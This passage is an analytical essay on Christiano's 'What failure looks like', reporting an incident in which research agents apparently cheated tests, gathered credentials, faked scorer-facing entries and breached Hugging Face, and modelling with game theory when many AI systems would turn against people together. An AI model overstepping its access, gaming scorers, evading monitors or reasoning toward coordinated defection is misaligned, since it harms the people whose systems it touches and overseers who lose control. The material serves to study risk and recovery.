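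Some of the evidence looks more like influence-seeking. In the same classification, 66 of the 100 agents had a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to gather access that might be useful to the group, and others risked or ended their own runs to get information for it. Acquiring general-purpose resources with no definite use in mind is roughly what early influence-seeking would look like. Here it mostly served a shared effort to cheat on a test, and nobody has shown that the agents were trying to gain lasting influence.

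Nobody has ruled it out either. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators of such incidents to ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI covered neither question.

The agents faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. As far as the investigators could tell, all of these entries were small tests. In the cases they saw, the agents' written reasoning about the faking was always aimed at the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. That's somewhat reassuring about their aims, but a method that can fool a scorer reading a transcript might also fool a person reading it.

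The investigation relied on an automated immune system. The investigators had six days on site and about 1.2 million message-board entries to review, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, do much of the reading. Agents running on the same model had carried out about 5% of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had sometimes misled them, though they noticed no case of this.

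In other ways, the overseers still had the advantage that Christiano says they need. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds and then carried on, and they didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning. OpenAI says that the monitors it now uses to read this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that it wasn't running them on these tests. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using hindsight from the incident. OpenAI could not have relied on other agents to raise the alarm. A few refused to join the attack, but the investigators found none that tried to alert a human.

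The Hugging Face incident was a serious failure, but people recovered from it. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack. It disclosed the breach on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By then a large share of the agents had already stopped, probably because an outside process had ended their runs on 12 July. Hugging Face had locked out the rest on 13 July. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, Fortune (2026) reports. OpenAI's monitoring detected a problem only on 19 July, when agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

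The setting also differs from that of the sudden story, in which failures occur in systems that the economy already uses. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind about 95% of the activity, and no customers depended on it. The case is closer to Christiano's caveat about fast progress, in which the same problems occur inside an AI laboratory.

The weeks before the attack fit the story better. As early as late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in the internal service. The security staff blocked one route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board that agents were then using. The leaders handling the outage didn't know how important the board was, so the cybersecurity tests resumed, and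 by 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI got a medium-sized warning because it handled the small ones badly. If its early-July repairs had worked, the agents might never have reached Hugging Face and outside investigators might never have read the transcripts, but the training would still have reinforced the prying. This is the situation Christiano worried about, although OpenAI might still have found the problem another way.

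### What people did afterwards

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It quarantined the research model and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It also began monitoring written reasoning in more of its training and testing, as a requirement. Staff should now pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says these measures led to significant costs and delays, much as Christiano expected of mitigation without a good technical solution.

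Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a second halt in September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer. The company promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI later gave a different reason for the halt, which was that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September.

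Training resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, during which OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it fixed what they found and saw no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The Straits Times adds that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about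 unauthorised activity by its agents.

Condon reports that lawmakers and technology experts have pressed AI companies to slow down while they build guardrails against agents that act on their own, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for a slowdown. OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again as AI develops and other problems emerge. President Trump, who thinks the fears are overblown, said the US was not going to be "putting on brakes", though he had agreed with China's president to share information on AI dangers.

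On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as one page long. Each company promises internal controls on its models during training and deployment, a team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the audits. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, which is roughly what happened in July. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several leading AI companies, and a new federal task force is considering whether existing liability laws could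 apply to them.

So the warning shot prompted a response, but governments have so far left most of it to the companies. The signatories later agreed on some deadlines with officials, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, more than six months after the attack.

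## When people could no longer recover from a correlated failure

People recovered from the attack on Hugging Face because the company's staff could lock the agents out and no hospital or power station depended on those agents. In the sudden story, people eventually lose both advantages. *What failure looks like* puts the threshold at the point where people could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together.

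Recovery here means regaining control, even if some of what was lost never comes back. A country that lost its automated banks and ran on paper for two years would have recovered, as long as people were still deciding what happened next. The point at which people can no longer recover depends on how much fails at once. They might cope with losing the payment system, but not with losing payments, electricity and the army in the same week.

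### What recovery depends on

Christiano's story implies several conditions for recovery, though he doesn't list them. The most obvious is how many essential functions people have automated, and how long they can do without each. For example, a town can manage for a month without its tax office, but not for a week without water.

Recovery also requires people who can do the work by hand and equipment that lets them. A water company can survive a software failure if its staff can still turn the valves by hand and know which ones to turn. In the slow story, people gradually lose these skills. Manual fallbacks also cost money every year and are almost never used, so a company under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut them. Christiano finds it hard to see how unaided people could withstand a correlated failure without a large, deliberate effort to depend less on brittle machines, and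 he notes that this effort might itself be very expensive.

In the sudden story, control of armed force would matter far more than in an ordinary breakdown, because some of the failed systems would resist. People might have to take back a data centre or a power station by force. They would need soldiers and weapons that still followed orders, and they might not have them if the army ran its communications and supplies on the failed systems.

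Whether people could recover also depends on how similar the systems are, which affects how many fail at once, and on whether AI could keep running without human labour.

### Whether AI could outlast people

In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, proposes a milestone for when people could no longer recover. It is reached when there is a population of AI systems that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. If everyone died of a plague, these systems could still run the power plants, repair the robots, mine the quartz and make new chips.

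Cotra debated the timing with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. He argues that robots are still far from matching the human body's dexterity, durability and low cost, and that some of the knowledge AI would need has never been written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that know-how because automating it is profitable, and that more capable systems could work out the rest by trial and error.

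For recovery, the weaker milestones they discuss may matter more. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and she wants someone to map the whole production chain and track how that number shrinks. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing helpers might be enough to sustain the systems. Lee doubts that it will fall that far soon, because many small jobs need a person on the spot, such as a job at a particular mine in Chile.

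So people could lose the ability to recover long before AI became self-sufficient. Their labour gives them leverage only if they can withhold it for long enough. If workers walked out of the chip factories, the chips already in data centres would keep working for years, while the workers would need food within days. Power plant operators could do more damage more quickly, if people still ran the plants.

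AI becoming self-sufficient wouldn't by itself make recovery impossible either. In another post, Ajeya Cotra describes a world in which every country relies wholly on an automated military and AI could trivially take over, and she places it well past the point where AI first becomes self-sufficient. Between those two points, AI might be able to survive without people while people still had armies that could defeat it.

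### Why systems might fail together

Suppose 100 systems each have a 5% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, the chance of losing 35 or more in the same month is less than one in a billion billion. If 35 of them run on one model that has a 5% chance of breaking down that month, the chance is at least 5%.

The simplest reason for systems to fail together is that they share a base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a small number of models already underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors, so a fault in one can spread to everything built on it. The attack on Hugging Face was an example, since a single research model was behind nearly all of it.

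Buying models from different companies protects against correlated failure less than one might hope, perhaps because the companies train on overlapping data with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

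On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher between models from the same company and about 8 points higher between models with the same architecture, with other features held fixed. More accurate models also agreed more in their mistakes, even across companies and architectures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities grew. They also had nine models grade other models' answers, and every grader gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An automated overseer could therefore miss mistakes that it would make itself.

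Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because a tempting wrong answer will attract otherwise unrelated models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for that. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, and for each pair they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general. They also measured how differently the two models wrote on a separate set of open-ended prompts, using a compression program to detect shared patterns in the text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, correlated failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 among those that wrote most differently. Variety seems to reduce correlated failure, but even the most varied pairs failed together more than chance predicts.

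Better models don't always fail more alike. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' errors on 62 questions and found a correlation of only 0.12 between the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, while eight other models had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. However, this is only one pair on a small set of questions.

The error correlation reported in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* deserves less weight. Spiro (2026) asked three models to predict 568 events and found an average error correlation of 0.77. But Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, so two models' errors on the same event both include its outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters give random forecasts, unrelated to the events or each other, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would still have a correlation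 of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86.

The usual remedy for unreliable parts is redundancy, where several systems do the same job and the majority decides. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote software to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. This time AI agents wrote 48 versions that passed an initial screen, using models from several companies and three programming languages. In a million random inputs, there were 429 on which two or more versions failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty versions made the same geometrical mistake of drawing the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, as the specification required.

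Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for groups of three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that potential gain.

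Systems can also fail together because they receive the same bad information. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied this with AI traders. They split each trader's behaviour into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average across N traders is:

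(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. In a test of seven models, the second term was about half of a single model's variance, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half of that variance.

In simulated markets, AI traders kept prices closer to the true value than random traders did, as long as the shared information was harmless. Ross and colleagues then gave every trader commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary was unanimous and told the traders to act on the lower estimate, so ordinary news would rarely do as much damage. A war or a cyberattack might come closer, because many systems would face the same unfamiliar situation or false reports at once.

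These experiments measured wrong answers, faulty code and bad trades. They can't give the probability that a power grid and a payment system will fail at the same time, and they don't test whether systems would deliberately stop cooperating, which depends on the systems' incentives. They do show that a city can't judge its redundancy by counting its suppliers.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative and not Christiano's. Suppose a society depends on 100 essential systems, and a shared fault would disable 35 of them. In calm times, people could replace 80 systems at once with manual work or older equipment. In a crisis they could replace only half as many, because staff are missing, roads are closed and everyone needs help at the same time. As these fallbacks decay, the number of systems people could replace in calm times falls by 5 a year.

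After t years, people can replace 80 − 5t systems in calm times and 40 − 2.5t in a crisis. They can recover as long as they can replace at least 35.

| Year | Replaceable in calm times | Replaceable in a crisis | Can people recover from losing 35? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 40 | Yes |
| 2 | 70 | 35 | Yes, but only just in a crisis |
| 5 | 55 | 27.5 | Only in calm times |
| 9 | 35 | 17.5 | Only just, and only in calm times |
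| 10 | 30 | 15 | No |

After year 2, people can't recover if the fault strikes in a crisis. After year 9, they can't recover whenever it strikes.

The seven years in between explain why Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. As dependence grows, recovery becomes impossible in a crisis before it becomes impossible in ordinary conditions. A crisis can also start the failure. Christiano imagines a few automated systems going wrong in response to a local shock, which makes the shock worse and pushes other systems further from the conditions they were trained for. Frightened people then make mistakes too. In the example, if a war knocked out just five more systems, people would be unable to recover in a crisis from the first year onward.

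Nothing has to happen on the day society passes year 2. All 100 systems still work, and the only change may be that a few technicians have retired and nobody has replaced them. A government drill might also miss the problem. In an ordinary week of year 2, people would replace 70 systems, twice as many as needed, and the government would probably call the drill a success. To find the weakness, planners would also have to simulate the missing staff and closed roads.

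Until the fault strikes, people can also regain the ability to recover from it. If they started rebuilding in year 4 and added 5 systems a year to their calm-time capacity, they could recover from the fault in a crisis again by year 6. Using different underlying models would also help. If this limited the fault to 20 systems, the crisis deadline would move from year 2 to year 8. So passing the threshold makes a particular failure unrecoverable but not inevitable.

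The example is optimistic because it assumes that none of the disabled systems resists being replaced. If some did, people would need both spare capacity and control of enough force to use it. The example also treats the 100 systems as interchangeable, but in reality a power failure could also stop the water pumps and the phones.

### Whether AI must defeat a united humanity

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman described the story as ending with AI systems controlling or creating military power and using it to dispossess humanity, which eventually couldn't fight back "even if unified". Christiano thought failure would presumably come before a robot army could defeat a united humanity. He expected failure soon after it became possible, and said there were easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He also worried that talking about a united humanity would make unity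 and stability seem like a solution, when he saw them as a stopgap.

Shulman agreed that AI could act earlier because humanity isn't united in practice, but he wanted readers to understand that AI would end up controlling the means of coercion. Christiano accepted that he had miscommunicated the end state and that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. He stood by the image of military leaders whose orders are ignored.

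By the end, the two mostly agreed about what would happen. Shulman cared more about making the outcome clear, and Christiano about when people lose the ability to prevent it. Christiano has the better argument about timing, because when people lose that ability depends on what they would actually do. Rival states might refuse to share engineers during a war, or suspect each other of causing the failure. Christiano also expects many people to sympathise with the AI systems. An AI that couldn't defeat everyone working together might still win if people were fighting each other.

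The example also shows why unity would only delay the crisis deadline. If cooperation let people keep three-quarters of their calm-time capacity in a crisis instead of half, the deadline would move from year 2 to between years 6 and 7. It would still arrive, because the fallbacks would still be decaying.

### How much of Ngo's criticism remains

Richard Ngo found the description of automated systems going "off the rails" too vague to constrain his expectations. He also complained that Christiano never says which shocks people could recover from.

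Even if people still controlled the military, they could be unable to recover if they lost control of basic infrastructure and ran out of food or water before they could restore supplies by hand. If they had months of supplies and an army that worked without the failed systems, they could probably retake the infrastructure. Military control matters most between these two cases, when people have time to act but meet resistance.

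That gives investigators something to look for, such as how long a city's water would last and how many soldiers could operate without automated communications, but it doesn't give them a date. Cotra is still asking for a map of how many people AI depends on, and a government would need a similar map of people's dependence on AI. Without it, it would be hard to say confidently which side of the threshold society is on, so Ngo was reasonable to lower his credence in a story that didn't specify a threshold.

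The conditions are less helpful in answering Ngo's question about how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from disabling them one at a time. Similar systems could fail together without any coordination, as many of the faulty interceptor programs did because they contained the same geometrical mistake. But to defend one another against engineers and soldiers, each system would also need a reason to help the others.

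## Why many systems would turn at the same time

Systems that share a flaw can break together by accident, but turning against people together is harder because a system that turns alone will probably lose everything it has. Christiano gives two accounts of the sudden breakdown in consecutive paragraphs of *What failure looks like*, without distinguishing them. In one, influence-seeking systems turn because they now care more about controlling what comes after a catastrophe than about continuing to act cooperatively. In the other, a shock sets off a chain of malfunctions.

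### Cascade and defection

Suppose a flood closes a major port. An automated freight scheduler trained only on normal traffic sends every lorry down the same coastal road, and the fuel stations along it run dry. The system that orders their fuel, which was never trained on such high demand, orders ten times too much, so stations elsewhere get nothing. A cascade like this can happen without any of the systems having an aim of its own. It requires systems that perform badly in unfamiliar conditions, and connections that carry one system's mistakes to the next.

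Defection requires more of the scheduler. It must have a goal that extends beyond today's deliveries, understand that its situation has changed, and expect to get away with turning. But defection doesn't require a malfunction. A defecting scheduler might run the lorries perfectly, keep fuel flowing to the data centres it depends on, and ignore the staff who try to override it.

An observer with enough time could probably tell a cascade of failures from a mass defection. In a cascade, failures spread along the connections between systems, and many of the failing systems damage their own operations as well. Engineers can fix a lot by restoring earlier conditions, such as by reopening the road or loading last month's software. Defecting systems would fail selectively, in places where failure gave them control. They would also resist the engineers, and restoring earlier conditions wouldn't make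 them cooperate again.

On the first day, it would be much harder to tell a revolt from a malfunction. A scheduler that ignores an override might be broken or disloyal, and a disloyal one has good reason to appear broken, because people would try to repair a broken system but use force against a disloyal one. Christiano concedes that the immediate consequences may look like any other breakdown of a complex, brittle system.

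A cascade of failures can create an opening for defection by tying up the engineers and soldiers who would otherwise stop it. But it can't produce Christiano's ending by itself, because even if it killed a great many people, the survivors would rebuild with no opponent. The explanation for why systems would turn at the same time therefore has to come from their incentives.

### When turning pays

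The change in incentives can be written as an inequality, which is an illustration and not Christiano's own. Let G be the influence a system gains if defection succeeds, L the influence it has left if defection fails, and C the influence it can expect from continued cooperation, with G larger than C and C larger than L. If p is the chance of success, a system that defects can expect pG + (1 − p)L. It does better by defecting when

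p > (C − L) / (G − L)

If G = 40 and L = 0, a minor system with C = 10 should defect once its chance of success exceeds 0.25, while a system that is already doing very well, with C = 36, should wait until the chance exceeds 0.9.

While people can still recover from a joint failure, p is close to zero and both systems stay loyal, whatever their long-term aims. Once people can't recover, p can be high, and the systems' behaviour can change even if their aims don't.

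Dependence on AI also affects the other terms. If a hospital can't run without a system that has just tried to seize control of it, the staff may have to keep using the system under guard. L would then no longer be zero, because the system loses less if its attempt fails. With L = 8, the minor system's bar falls from 0.25 to about 0.06.

The inequality assumes that a system values each unit of influence equally, which may be wrong. A more cautious system, which valued influence in proportion to the square root of the amount, would need a chance of 0.5 where the original system needed 0.25.

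### Why each system's chances depend on the others

Suppose there are 100 equally important systems, and people could handle any 34 of them turning but not 35. A system that expects the others to stay loyal will stay loyal too, because it would fail if it turned alone. If it expects all the others to turn, it will join them, because it is certain to succeed. If every system holds the same one of these expectations, that expectation comes true.

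Economists have studied this structure for decades because it also describes bank runs, currency crises and revolutions. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) starts from a simple version in which each of many agents decides whether to attack the regime. An attacker gets 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, and an agent who stays out gets zero. The regime falls if the share of agents attacking reaches θ, which measures the regime's strength. An agent should therefore attack when it thinks the chance of success is at least c.

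This is also the condition for defection. Subtracting C from a defector's payoffs and dividing by G − L gives 1 − c and −c, with c = (C − L)/(G − L). Angeletos and colleagues note that when everyone knows θ and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, meaning outcomes where no agent would gain by changing its choice alone. In one, everybody attacks and the regime falls, and in the other, nobody attacks and it survives. General cooperation and general defection can therefore both be stable in the same world, among the same systems with the same aims.

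Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used a related model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In the model, citizens hide their dislike of the government while the opposition looks weak, because opposing it alone brings punishment and little reward. Each would switch sides once the opposition seemed large enough, and those who dislike the government most would switch first. In one of his examples, nobody openly opposes the government, and a rumour that 15% of people openly oppose it would soon die out. If people came to believe that a little over 20% did, those who dislike the government most would start to oppose it openly, and others would follow until everyone had switched.

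In another of Kuran's examples, no rumour about the size of the opposition could start a revolution, because too few people want change or the rewards for loyalty are too great. The government has unanimous public support in both examples, so the two societies look the same from outside. In September 1977 the CIA judged the Shah of Iran's position very secure, but he fled 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

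The comparison with AI holds only in part. Kuran's citizens assume that one person can't affect the outcome, so they choose sides for the personal rewards and the relief of not having to pretend. A system that runs a country's power grid could affect the outcome a great deal, and nobody knows whether pretending would be a burden to it. But people who hide their views from the government also hide them from each other. Similarly, influence-seeking systems that had fooled their overseers might have fooled one another too, so that none would know how many allies it had.

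### How a public shock could tip them

If both outcomes are stable, something has to determine which one occurs. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, argue that there are two equilibria partly because the model unrealistically assumes that everyone knows the exact state of the world and is certain what everyone else will do. If each agent instead has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the regime's strength, only one equilibrium remains in a large class of these games. In that equilibrium, each agent attacks if its estimate falls below a cutoff and otherwise holds back.

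An agent whose estimate of the regime's strength suggests that it will fall on its own should attack whatever the others do. An agent with a slightly higher estimate knows that some of the others probably have the lower one and will attack, which makes attacking worthwhile for it too. The same reasoning applies in reverse from the other extreme, where the regime is too strong for anyone to attack, and the two lines of reasoning meet at the cutoff. Morris and Shin show that when the estimates are very accurate, an agent can find the cutoff by assuming that the share of others attacking is equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%.

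In the sudden story, a system using this shortcut puts the chance of success at 1 − θ, where θ is the share of systems that must turn for people to be unable to recover. It turns when that chance exceeds c, which happens when θ is below 1 − c. Minor systems, with c = 0.25, turn once θ falls below 75%. If all the systems were doing well, with c = 0.9, they would wait until θ fell below 10%.

So defection could come well after the threshold Christiano describes. People lose the ability to recover from a failure of every system as soon as θ reaches 100%. θ then falls as they automate more and let their fallbacks decay. But at 90%, neither kind of system would turn, because each would doubt that enough others would join it. During that period, people would be alive only because the systems couldn't rely on each other. Christiano's essay doesn't discuss this period between the lost ability to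 recover and the change in the systems' incentives.

A public shock could push the required share below the cutoff in a day. Suppose that on Monday 80% of the minor systems would have to turn, and on Tuesday a cyberattack disables the control rooms from which people can shut systems down, which lowers the figure to 60%. When the news reports the attack, every system learns that people have become weaker and that every other system has learned this too, so none of them has to send a message. Since 60% is below the cutoff of 75%, they all turn.

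Public news has more effect than its content alone would justify, because each agent also learns from it what the others have heard. Morris and Shin use this to explain why financial markets seem to overreact to central bank announcements. In their main example, if public news and private information are equally accurate, the public news can count for about twice as much as it would if agents didn't care what others did. This effect is a better reason to expect defection during a war or a serious cyberattack than people being busy, though that also contributes.

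However, the cutoff is unique only if agents rely mostly on private information. Morris and Shin find that the game again has several equilibria when public information is accurate enough relative to private information. AI systems that share a base model and read the same reports might be in this situation, in which case a shock would make general defection possible but not certain. In the dynamic version of the game, Angeletos and colleagues likewise find quiet phases, when no attack can happen, and phases of distress, when a large attack can happen but may not. Public news can move the agents from one phase to the other.

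### Would the most powerful systems keep order?

Richard Ngo made the main objection in the comments on *What failure looks like*. He argued that the most influential of the influence-seeking systems also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so he expected them to police each other and strengthen the safeguards against one. He compared them to world leaders. People today might be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but simultaneous coups are still unlikely unless the leaders can also coordinate and make commitments that would bind them afterwards.

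The inequality supports the first half of this. A system with C = 36 needs a 90% chance of success and would benefit from reporting a rival preparing to turn. Policing would also raise θ, since the conspirators would have to defeat the loyal systems as well as people.

Wei Dai replied that causing a catastrophe might become a faster or surer way to gain influence than working within the rules. The systems might predict that people would eventually coordinate to take back influence from them. They might expect to seize a lot of human property in the confusion, or expect frightened people to give them more power to deal with the emergency.

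Dai's first reason is the strongest, because C is the influence a system expects to have, not what it has today. If a system with 36 learns that a new law will probably cut it to 12, its bar falls from 0.9 to 0.3. A reform movement about to succeed could therefore provoke the defection it was meant to prevent. His other two reasons involve factors that raise G or make success more likely.

Another problem with Ngo's objection is that it treats loyalty as a way to avoid the catastrophe, when a loyal system can still lose its influence if the others turn and win. The most influential systems have the most to lose by starting a revolt, but they can also lose a lot by staying loyal if one succeeds. Suppose a loyal system would be left with 5 if the others won, and that its own choice is too small to affect who wins. With G = 40, L = 0 and C = 36, it should now turn when the chance of success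 exceeds about 0.51, compared with 0.9 before.

Dai pointed to China's warlord era to show that such a failure doesn't need especially strong coordination or commitments. The era is usually dated from President Yuan Shikai's death in 1916. Many military commanders became warlords without making a binding agreement to divide the country between them. Once the central government was weak, a commander had little to gain by staying loyal to it.

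The example answers Ngo's claim about binding commitments, but it is a poor match for a sudden turn. The commanders broke away over years, formed alliances and spent much of the period fighting each other. The revolution of 1911 is a closer match. After soldiers mutinied in Wuchang that October, most of China's provinces broke with the ruling Qing dynasty within about two months. The mutiny was the sort of public event that shows everyone at once that a government is weak, although some of the rebels belonged to the same revolutionary societies.

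Economists also model coups within a single country that need no binding agreement. In *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), each potential participant, such as a military officer or a member of the political elite, joins if his private estimate of the regime's strength is low enough. Ngo's analogy, however, involves many countries. A coup in France does little to help a coup in Japan, so the leaders have less reason to move together than AI systems facing the same human opponents would.

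Dai thought instead that world leaders don't all launch coups because most of them, especially in rich democracies, see no way to further their own values by doing so. A president who already gets to pursue her aims might not know what to do with absolute power. In the inequality, her G is barely larger than her C, so only a near-certain chance of success would tempt her. Whether influence-seeking AI would be like this depends on its aims, and the paperclip-seeking policy in Christiano's example would always have a use for more factories.

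Ngo then narrowed the question to whether a group of systems large enough to cause the catastrophe and benefit from it could coordinate while other systems opposed them. He thought this would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. This is plausible because fewer systems have to coordinate when each has more power. If success takes 36% of all automated power, 36 systems with 1% each would have to turn, but only three with 12% each.

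Dai asked whether the systems wouldn't eventually reach that point if people never solved alignment. Ngo said they probably would, but he was quite uncertain. He said it depended on how the balance between attack and defence changed, how many powerful systems were mostly aligned, whether influence-seekers were willing to take risks, what institutions they set up to govern themselves, and how compatible their preferences were with people's. By then Ngo was mostly questioning whether things would go badly in this particular way. Dai's main alternative was that the systems would expect to end up with nearly everything anyway and see no reason to disrupt the existing arrangement, which Dai considered almost as bad.

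Dai has the stronger argument on whether many systems could defect at the same time. They wouldn't need to agree to it beforehand, and having influence now doesn't guarantee that a system will stay loyal. But Ngo's objection is still a reason to expect delay. Powerful systems that expected to keep their position would hold off for longer, and they would have reason to stop weaker ones from trying. Christiano's claim that failure should come soon after it becomes possible needs an argument that these powerful systems wouldn't hold off for long, and neither he nor Dai gave one.

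### The incentive to move first

niplav's point about systems turning early was part of a broader doubt about the sudden story. A "collective treacherous turn", as niplav called it, would require a fairly high level of coordination between systems of very different intelligence, and the systems would need to know very early that they wanted to turn.

The first system to turn might well gain more, but the extra gain can't make up for having no allies. If turning first brought a gain of 60 instead of 40, the minimum chance of success that would justify turning would fall from 0.25 to about 0.17 for the minor system. Its actual chance, alone against people and 99 loyal systems, might be 0.01, so a system that judged this correctly would wait.

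Premature attempts would more likely come from systems that judge badly or have little to lose. Companies replace their AI models often, and a system that expects to be retired next month has a C of nearly zero, so almost any chance of success would be enough for it to try. niplav's point therefore fits well with Ngo's, because the influential systems wait while those about to be replaced make the attempts that alert people to the danger.

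The systems would also learn from a failed attempt. In the model of Angeletos and colleagues, when a regime survives an attack, agents learn that it isn't very weak, which discourages further attacks until they receive new information. Crushing an early revolt might therefore protect people for a while, even if they changed nothing afterwards. The protection would wear off as people automated more and the systems gathered new evidence about how well people could resist.

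A small attempt could instead encourage other systems to act. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025) describes a model by de Mesquita in which a revolutionary vanguard uses small-scale violence to signal that the regime is vulnerable, which may lead many more people to join. If an automated company seized a port and held it for a month, every other influence-seeking system would learn how slowly people respond.

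niplav's objection works against a version of the story in which every system waits for the same perfect moment. It doesn't rule out a joint turn, because early attempts can encourage one as well as prevent it. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how quickly people defeat the early attempts and whether they then make the next one harder. niplav also expected that AI systems could cooperate by merging their goals, which would make coordination easier, and thought the sudden story still held up pretty well.

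### One treacherous turn or many

Kokotajlo compares the sudden story with Bostrom's treacherous turn step by step. The stage when Bostrom's AI prepares in secret corresponds to Christiano's systems gaining influence by gaming tests. The turn corresponds to the point when those systems start to put controlling the aftermath ahead of existing institutions, and the takeover to the day when military leaders find their orders ignored.

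The steps match as far as each system's motives go, but the mapping leaves out a difference suggested by Davis's word "piecemeal". Bostrom's single AI only has to judge whether it is strong enough to win. Each of Christiano's systems also has to judge what the others will do, without asking them openly, and a mistake could be fatal. This could delay or prevent the turn, so people's chances differ between the two stories even when the systems' motives are the same.

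The difference shrinks if many of the systems are copies. Suppose 40 of the 100 systems run on one model, receive the same news and reason in the same way. If people can't recover from losing 35, the outcome depends on how that one model reasons, which brings the story close to Bostrom's again. Dai raised a related possibility in another comment: AI systems might merge or become clones of one another to avoid the difficulty people have coordinating. Christiano considered this one of many factors that could make the risks worse without changing the broad outline.

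### Whether AI agents coordinate without instructions

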